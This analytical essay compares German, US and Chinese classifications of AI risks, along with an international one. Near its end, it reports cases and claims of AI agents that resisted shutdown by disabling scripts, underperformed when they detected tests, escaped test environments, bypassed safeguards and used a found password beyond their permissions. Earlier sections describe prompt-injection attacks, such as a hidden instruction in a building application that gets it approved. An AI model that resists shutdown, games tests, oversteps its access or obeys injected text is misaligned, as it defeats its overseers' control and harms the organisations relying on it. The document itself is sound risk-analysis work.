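The 2025 list has no separate entry for AI agents. In August 2026, the BSI and Germany's domestic intelligence service warned of growing dangers from powerful AI systems, though they also saw opportunities. n-tv's *Sicherheitsbehörden warnen vor Bedrohung durch mächtige KI-Systeme* (2026) connects the warning with an OpenAI agent that had begun to act on its own. The BSI's definition counts such a case as proper use if nobody intends harm. The closest entry in that category is R3 (2025), incorrect response to inputs, but this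 understates the problem of an agent taking actions nobody asked for.

The BSI's advice on hidden instructions has changed less than the technology. In 2025 it published the separate guide to evasion attacks that Paganini describes. The summary of the 2025 edition had already identified the most dangerous combination: an LLM that processes content from insecure sources, can access sensitive information and has a channel through which that information can leak.

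This combination is now widely known as the "lethal trifecta". The term appears in slides that the Landkreistag, the association of German counties, published for the municipal security congress where Häger spoke in April 2026. The slides list web pages, documents and images as untrusted sources. The possible channels include loading an external image, opening a web page and calling a tool. This is more practical for an operator than a row of twelve crosses in a table, because removing any one of the three elements prevents this kind of leak.

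The slides also contain an example that the trifecta does not cover. A building application includes instructions for the model to approve it immediately and without conditions, along with a false statement that there is nothing left to check. The result is "approved". The attack leaks nothing and would work without sensitive data or an outside channel. An authority that lets a model prepare decisions therefore needs a person to review them (M20 (2025)), even if it has sealed off its data well.

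### Use in Germany

There is little sign that German authorities or companies have adopted the three categories. Digital Policy Alert lists the report as "adopted", but that is not evidence that they use the categories.

The federal digital ministry, BMDS, has issued guidelines for AI in the federal administration. They are organised by reader, much like the BSI's 2023 edition, with separate principles for users and for authorities. The ministry tells users to enter data responsibly and to check generated content, which matches M18 and M20 (2025). Such advice is too common to show that the ministry took it from the BSI.

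The digital industry association Bitkom (2025) published its own guide to AI and information security three months after the BSI's third edition. The guide reported that only 20% of companies used AI and attributed this partly to worries about new and unknown risks. Both publications address companies with such worries, but that does not show that Bitkom adopted the BSI's classification.

The BSI's annual situation report uses a different scheme, in which an actor (the threat) exploits a weakness (the attack surface) and the damage depends on how resilient the victim is. This scheme covers both misuse and attacks, since criminals who use AI are part of the threat and a company's own vulnerable AI systems are part of the attack surface. It does not cover a model that gives an honest user a made-up fact, because the scheme assumes an attacker.

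## How other governments sort the same risks

Other governments' classifications leave gaps, as the scheme in the BSI's situation report does, and the gaps depend on what each classification sorts by. The US standards institute NIST has published two classifications. One covers only attacks and sorts them by the attacker's goal, while the other lists risks of generative AI under headings that mostly name a harm. China's framework sorts risks by their source. A multinational report on advanced AI separates malfunctions, malicious use and effects on society. This grouping is the closest to the BSI's sorting by intent, but it has no separate group for attacks.

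### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, offer a common vocabulary for people who secure AI systems or write standards for them. Like the BSI's report, it is voluntary guidance. They sort attacks on generative AI first by what the attacker wants:

- In an availability breakdown, the attacker keeps other people from using the system reliably.
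- In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system produce output that serves the attacker's ends.
- In a privacy compromise, the attacker obtains restricted information, such as training data or the documents a model can consult.
- In misuse enablement, the attacker gets around restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use.

They also classify attacks by the stage of the model's life and by what the attacker controls and knows. One technique can therefore appear under several goals. A hidden instruction on a web page can make an assistant run expensive queries until it slows down (availability), recommend an inferior product (integrity) or send the chat to an outsider (privacy). The BSI covers all three outcomes in one entry, R28 (2025), and marks twelve countermeasures for it in a single table row. The row doesn't show which measure helps against which outcome, so an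 operator who mainly fears slow service can't tell from it that a cap on computing power matters far more than a block on external images.

Separating goal from technique also helps with jailbreaks. In one of the BSI's examples, someone tricks a chatbot into writing that cats are dogs. The technique belongs under attacks and the purpose under misuse. Vassilev and colleagues would classify the goal as misuse enablement and the technique as a direct prompting attack, so one description covers the case. They don't specify what the person wants to do with the output, because the ways around a model's restrictions are much the same whatever the purpose.

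The drawback is that the taxonomy leaves out misuse when there is no restriction to get around. For example, a criminal who asks an unrestricted model for a phishing e-mail is not attacking the model. The BSI agrees that this is not an attack on AI, but it still gives the risk a category, which is more useful to the company that receives the e-mail.

The two schemes also use the term "evasion" differently. The BSI includes prompt injection among its "evasion attacks", while Vassilev and colleagues list evasion only among attacks on predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast. Of the BSI's three evasion risks, only R27 (2025), altering a text to mislead an automated filter, resembles evasion in their sense. A company reconciling a German risk analysis with an American one should match risks by description rather than by group name.

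The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues excludes failures that don't involve an adversary, such as inaccuracy, so it leaves out most of the risks the BSI lists under proper use.

### Twelve risks in alphabetical order

NIST covers many of these failures in a separate publication. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually known as the Generative AI Profile, applies the institute's general advice on managing AI risks to generative models. President Biden had ordered it in an executive order on AI. It defines twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

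| Risks in NIST's profile | Closest entries in the BSI's 2025 edition |
|---|---|
| Information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | R12, which deals mainly with cybercrime |
| Confabulation (invented content) | R4 |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | R5, R10 |
| Data privacy | R2, R13, R22, R25 |
| Environmental impacts | None |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | R5, R9 |
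| Human-AI configuration, including excessive trust | R8 |
| Information integrity | R10 |
| Information security | R11, R14 and most of the attacks |
| Intellectual property | R5, R22 |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | R10 |
| Value chain and component integration | R1, R17, R19 |

The list is in alphabetical order and has no higher-level categories. NIST named each risk after an outcome ("confabulation"), something people could lose ("data privacy") or a place where problems enter ("value chain"). The headings are easy to recognise, but they overlap and don't show whether an organisation faces an opponent.

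NIST's information security category includes both criminals who use AI for phishing and malware and criminals who attack AI through prompt injection or poisoned training data, though NIST describes these as two distinct risks. The BSI's report covers them separately, so a company that uses no AI, and needs to prepare only for the phishing and malware, can read the misuse chapter and skip the attacks.

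However, the profile covers harms that the BSI omits. NIST cites an estimate that training one language model can emit as much carbon as 300 return flights between New York and San Francisco. It also discusses people who become emotionally entangled with chatbots, and warns of "algorithmic monocultures", in which many employers or lenders rely on the same model and so make the same mistake at the same time. The BSI's entry on dependence, R1 (2025), looks at one organisation's relationship with its provider, but managing that relationship well would not stop a bank from turning down the same applicants as every other bank.

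### Malfunction, misuse and society

NIST also suggests grouping its twelve risks into technical risks or malfunctions, misuse by humans, and risks to society or whole ecosystems. It derived this grouping in part from the interim version of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. That multinational report, now called the International AI Safety Report, is written to inform governments about the evidence on general-purpose AI.

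NIST's first two groups look much like the BSI's proper use and misuse, but the boundary between them is in a different place. NIST puts human-AI configuration, which includes excessive trust in a model's output, under misuse by humans, while the BSI puts it under proper use, as R8 (2025). If an official accepts a false summary without checking it, the BSI treats this as proper use because the official meant no harm. In NIST's grouping it is closer to misuse, since NIST also uses that word for people who are not adversaries.

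The BSI's choice seems better for planning. An organisation that groups overtrust with criminal misuse may respond with rules and penalties, but convincing output makes mistakes like the official's easy to make. Clearer explanations and enough time to check the output would help more. NIST's grouping does usefully draw attention to what people do, whereas the BSI's category could suggest that only the model needs fixing.

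NIST places all of information security under misuse by humans, so prompt injection and poisoning also fall there. A company would have to separate threats to its own models from threats that other people's models pose to it. Data privacy appears in all three groups, and NIST acknowledges that some risks cut across them, so overlaps are not unique to the BSI's scheme.

### China's framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covers all kinds of AI, including robots. TC260 is China's national cybersecurity standards committee, and Sheehan and Singer (2025) call it the country's most influential AI standards body in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. The committee prepared the new version under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China and published it on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

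China's AI Safety Governance Framework has three categories of risk. Inherent risks come from defects in AI models, algorithms, data and computing infrastructure. Application risks arise when people or organisations use AI, whether by mistake or with bad intentions. Derivative risks are AI's effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, including, at the extreme, a loss of human control. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the 2025 version added this last category.

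TC260's scheme gives much less weight to intent than the BSI's. It lists invented content and injection attacks together as weaknesses of the model, and flawed training data and deliberate poisoning together as problems with data. This grouping suits an engineer who has to repair a component. The BSI's own table of countermeasures gives it some support, since accidental misreading of text, R3 (2025), and hidden instructions, R28 (2025), share nearly all their measures. But the engineer still has to know whether somebody will search for the weakness, and the BSI's categories are more helpful for that.

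Sorting by component does not remove overlaps either. TC260's entry on poisoning includes tampering with web pages that a model reads while in operation. Adding a hidden instruction to such a page is therefore both an injection attack, which is a model risk, and tampering with a data source, which is a data risk.

TC260's framework treats dependence on suppliers as a matter between states. TC260 warns that certain countries use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software and services. A German authority that relies on a foreign model could face the same problem. The BSI warns in R1 (2025) that a company may have no control over whether a provider keeps its model available, but this would not lead the authority to consider export controls.

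TC260 also provides for grading risks by area of use, the system's level of intelligence and scale of use. The BSI leaves all such weighting to each organisation, and the same 28 entries in its list apply to a minor chatbot and to a system that prepares official decisions.

### Five cases in five schemes

The table compares the classifications using the same five cases. The last column uses the three groups that NIST derived from the international report.

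| Case | BSI, 2025 edition | Vassilev and colleagues | NIST's profile | TC260 | International grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model invents a court citation | Proper use, R4 | Out of scope | Confabulation | Inherent: invented output | Malfunction |
| A model writes a phishing e-mail on request | Misuse, R11 | Misuse enablement, but only if the request gets around a restriction | Information security | Application | Misuse |
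| A web page contains a hidden instruction | Attack, R28 | Availability, integrity or privacy, depending on the goal | Information security | Inherent: injection attack | Misuse |
| An agent takes an unauthorised action that nobody intended | Proper use by default, nearest to R3 | Out of scope | No clear entry | Inherent or application | Malfunction |
| Jobs disappear across an economy | No entry | Out of scope | An example of a wider effect, but not one of the twelve risks | Derivative | Society |

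The BSI handles the first three cases well. It puts each in a different category, with a specific entry, and each calls for different preparation. A law firm has to check citations. Any company with e-mail has to expect phishing, whether or not it uses AI. Only a company whose model reads outside content has to deal with hidden instructions. No other scheme in the table separates the three cases as clearly, although the profile comes close.

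### Harm that nobody intended

The fourth case has already happened. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British members of parliament on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that AI agents have broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards.

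The BSI counts such a case as proper use, which is right as far as the user is concerned. But the nearest entry, R3 (2025), does not quite fit. Alt and colleagues include unauthorised actions there, such as unwanted purchases or deleted e-mails, but explain them as the result of the model misunderstanding its input or taking a sentence on a web page for an instruction.

An agent can also understand its instructions correctly but do something unauthorised to carry them out. Suppose an authority tells an agent to complete a report by Friday. The agent lacks access to a database it needs, so it uses an employee's password that it finds in a shared folder. The report is correct and on time. The title of R3, "Incorrect response to inputs", hardly describes this failure, because the problem is how the agent got the data.

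According to TC260's framework, a model may obtain permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around security measures or deceive its testers to complete a task. The framework reports that some models changed or disabled the script meant to shut them down. Others deliberately performed worse once they detected a test, or broke out of an isolated test environment into real systems to improve their scores.

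These examples mean that an organisation also has to plan for workarounds. They are most likely where a restriction blocks the agent's task, so the tests on ordinary material that reveal accidental misreadings can miss them. The BSI's table marks comprehensive tests, M11 (2025), for R3, but operators learn less from those tests if a model behaves differently when it detects them.

The table also marks limited rights, M17 (2025), and logging, M19 (2025). Both remain sensible, but they work only if the agent can't change them. In the example, the authority had denied the agent access to the database but left a password within its reach. The authority needs controls strong enough to stop a determined intruder, even though it correctly concluded in its risk analysis that nobody is attacking.

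The BSI's scheme is weaker still for outsiders. TC260 lists agents that carry out cyberattacks on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. An organisation whose server is entered by such an agent has suffered an intrusion, but there is no attacker under the BSI's definition, which requires an individual who acts deliberately. The incident therefore counts as somebody else's proper use of a model, and the victim would have no reason to look for it under that category.

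Vassilev and colleagues have a similar difficulty. A case is within their scope if an outsider hijacks an agent through a hidden instruction, but not if the agent does the same thing unprompted, and the victim may be unable to tell which happened. NIST's profile has no suitable heading, partly because it left out speculative risks of more advanced systems when it appeared in 2024. "Malfunction" in the international grouping fits best, since it requires neither an attacker nor a misread input, though the label alone gives little guidance on what to do.

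A company that runs agents could solve its part of the problem within the BSI's categories by adding an entry under proper use for agents that pursue an authorised goal by unauthorised means. It could then plan for that risk with controls as strict as those for an attack. TC260 covers this behaviour more explicitly, but spreads it over entries on models, agents and cybersecurity.

### Job losses and the limits of IT security

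None of the BSI's 28 risks covers job losses across an economy. NIST names labour markets as an example of effects beyond a single organisation but does not include them among its twelve risks. In China's framework, job losses belong with the derivative risks, which include changes to the structure of society. Sheehan and Singer found that the 2025 version also includes effects on the labour market. Job losses would fit among the risks to society in the international grouping.

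The BSI has a good reason to leave out job losses. It wrote the report for individual organisations, and none of its countermeasures would let a company prevent unemployment elsewhere. AI can also cause job losses without any fault in the technology. A system that gives correct answers, protects its data and resists every attack would pass a security test, and its owner could still dismiss the people who used to do the work.

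The boundary is less clear than this argument suggests, because Alt and colleagues already go beyond IT security in the narrow sense. R5 (2025) includes bias and copyright, and R9 (2025) covers the deterioration of models as AI-generated text fills the internet, a problem to which no single company contributes much. In their introduction to misuse, they also warn that people may come to doubt genuine information. Bias, copyright problems and deteriorating models all show up in the output of a model an organisation uses, whereas unemployment and carbon emissions do not.

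That limit works for a report on security, but an authority that relies on the list alone could overlook consequences it would have to answer for. It would need another source before deciding whether a project is worthwhile, such as NIST's profile, which covers energy use, or China's framework, which covers employment.

Staffing can also affect security directly. The BSI recommends that people review outputs before using them (M20, 2025). If an authority introduces a model to cut the posts of officials who know the subject, it may have nobody left who can recognise a wrong answer.
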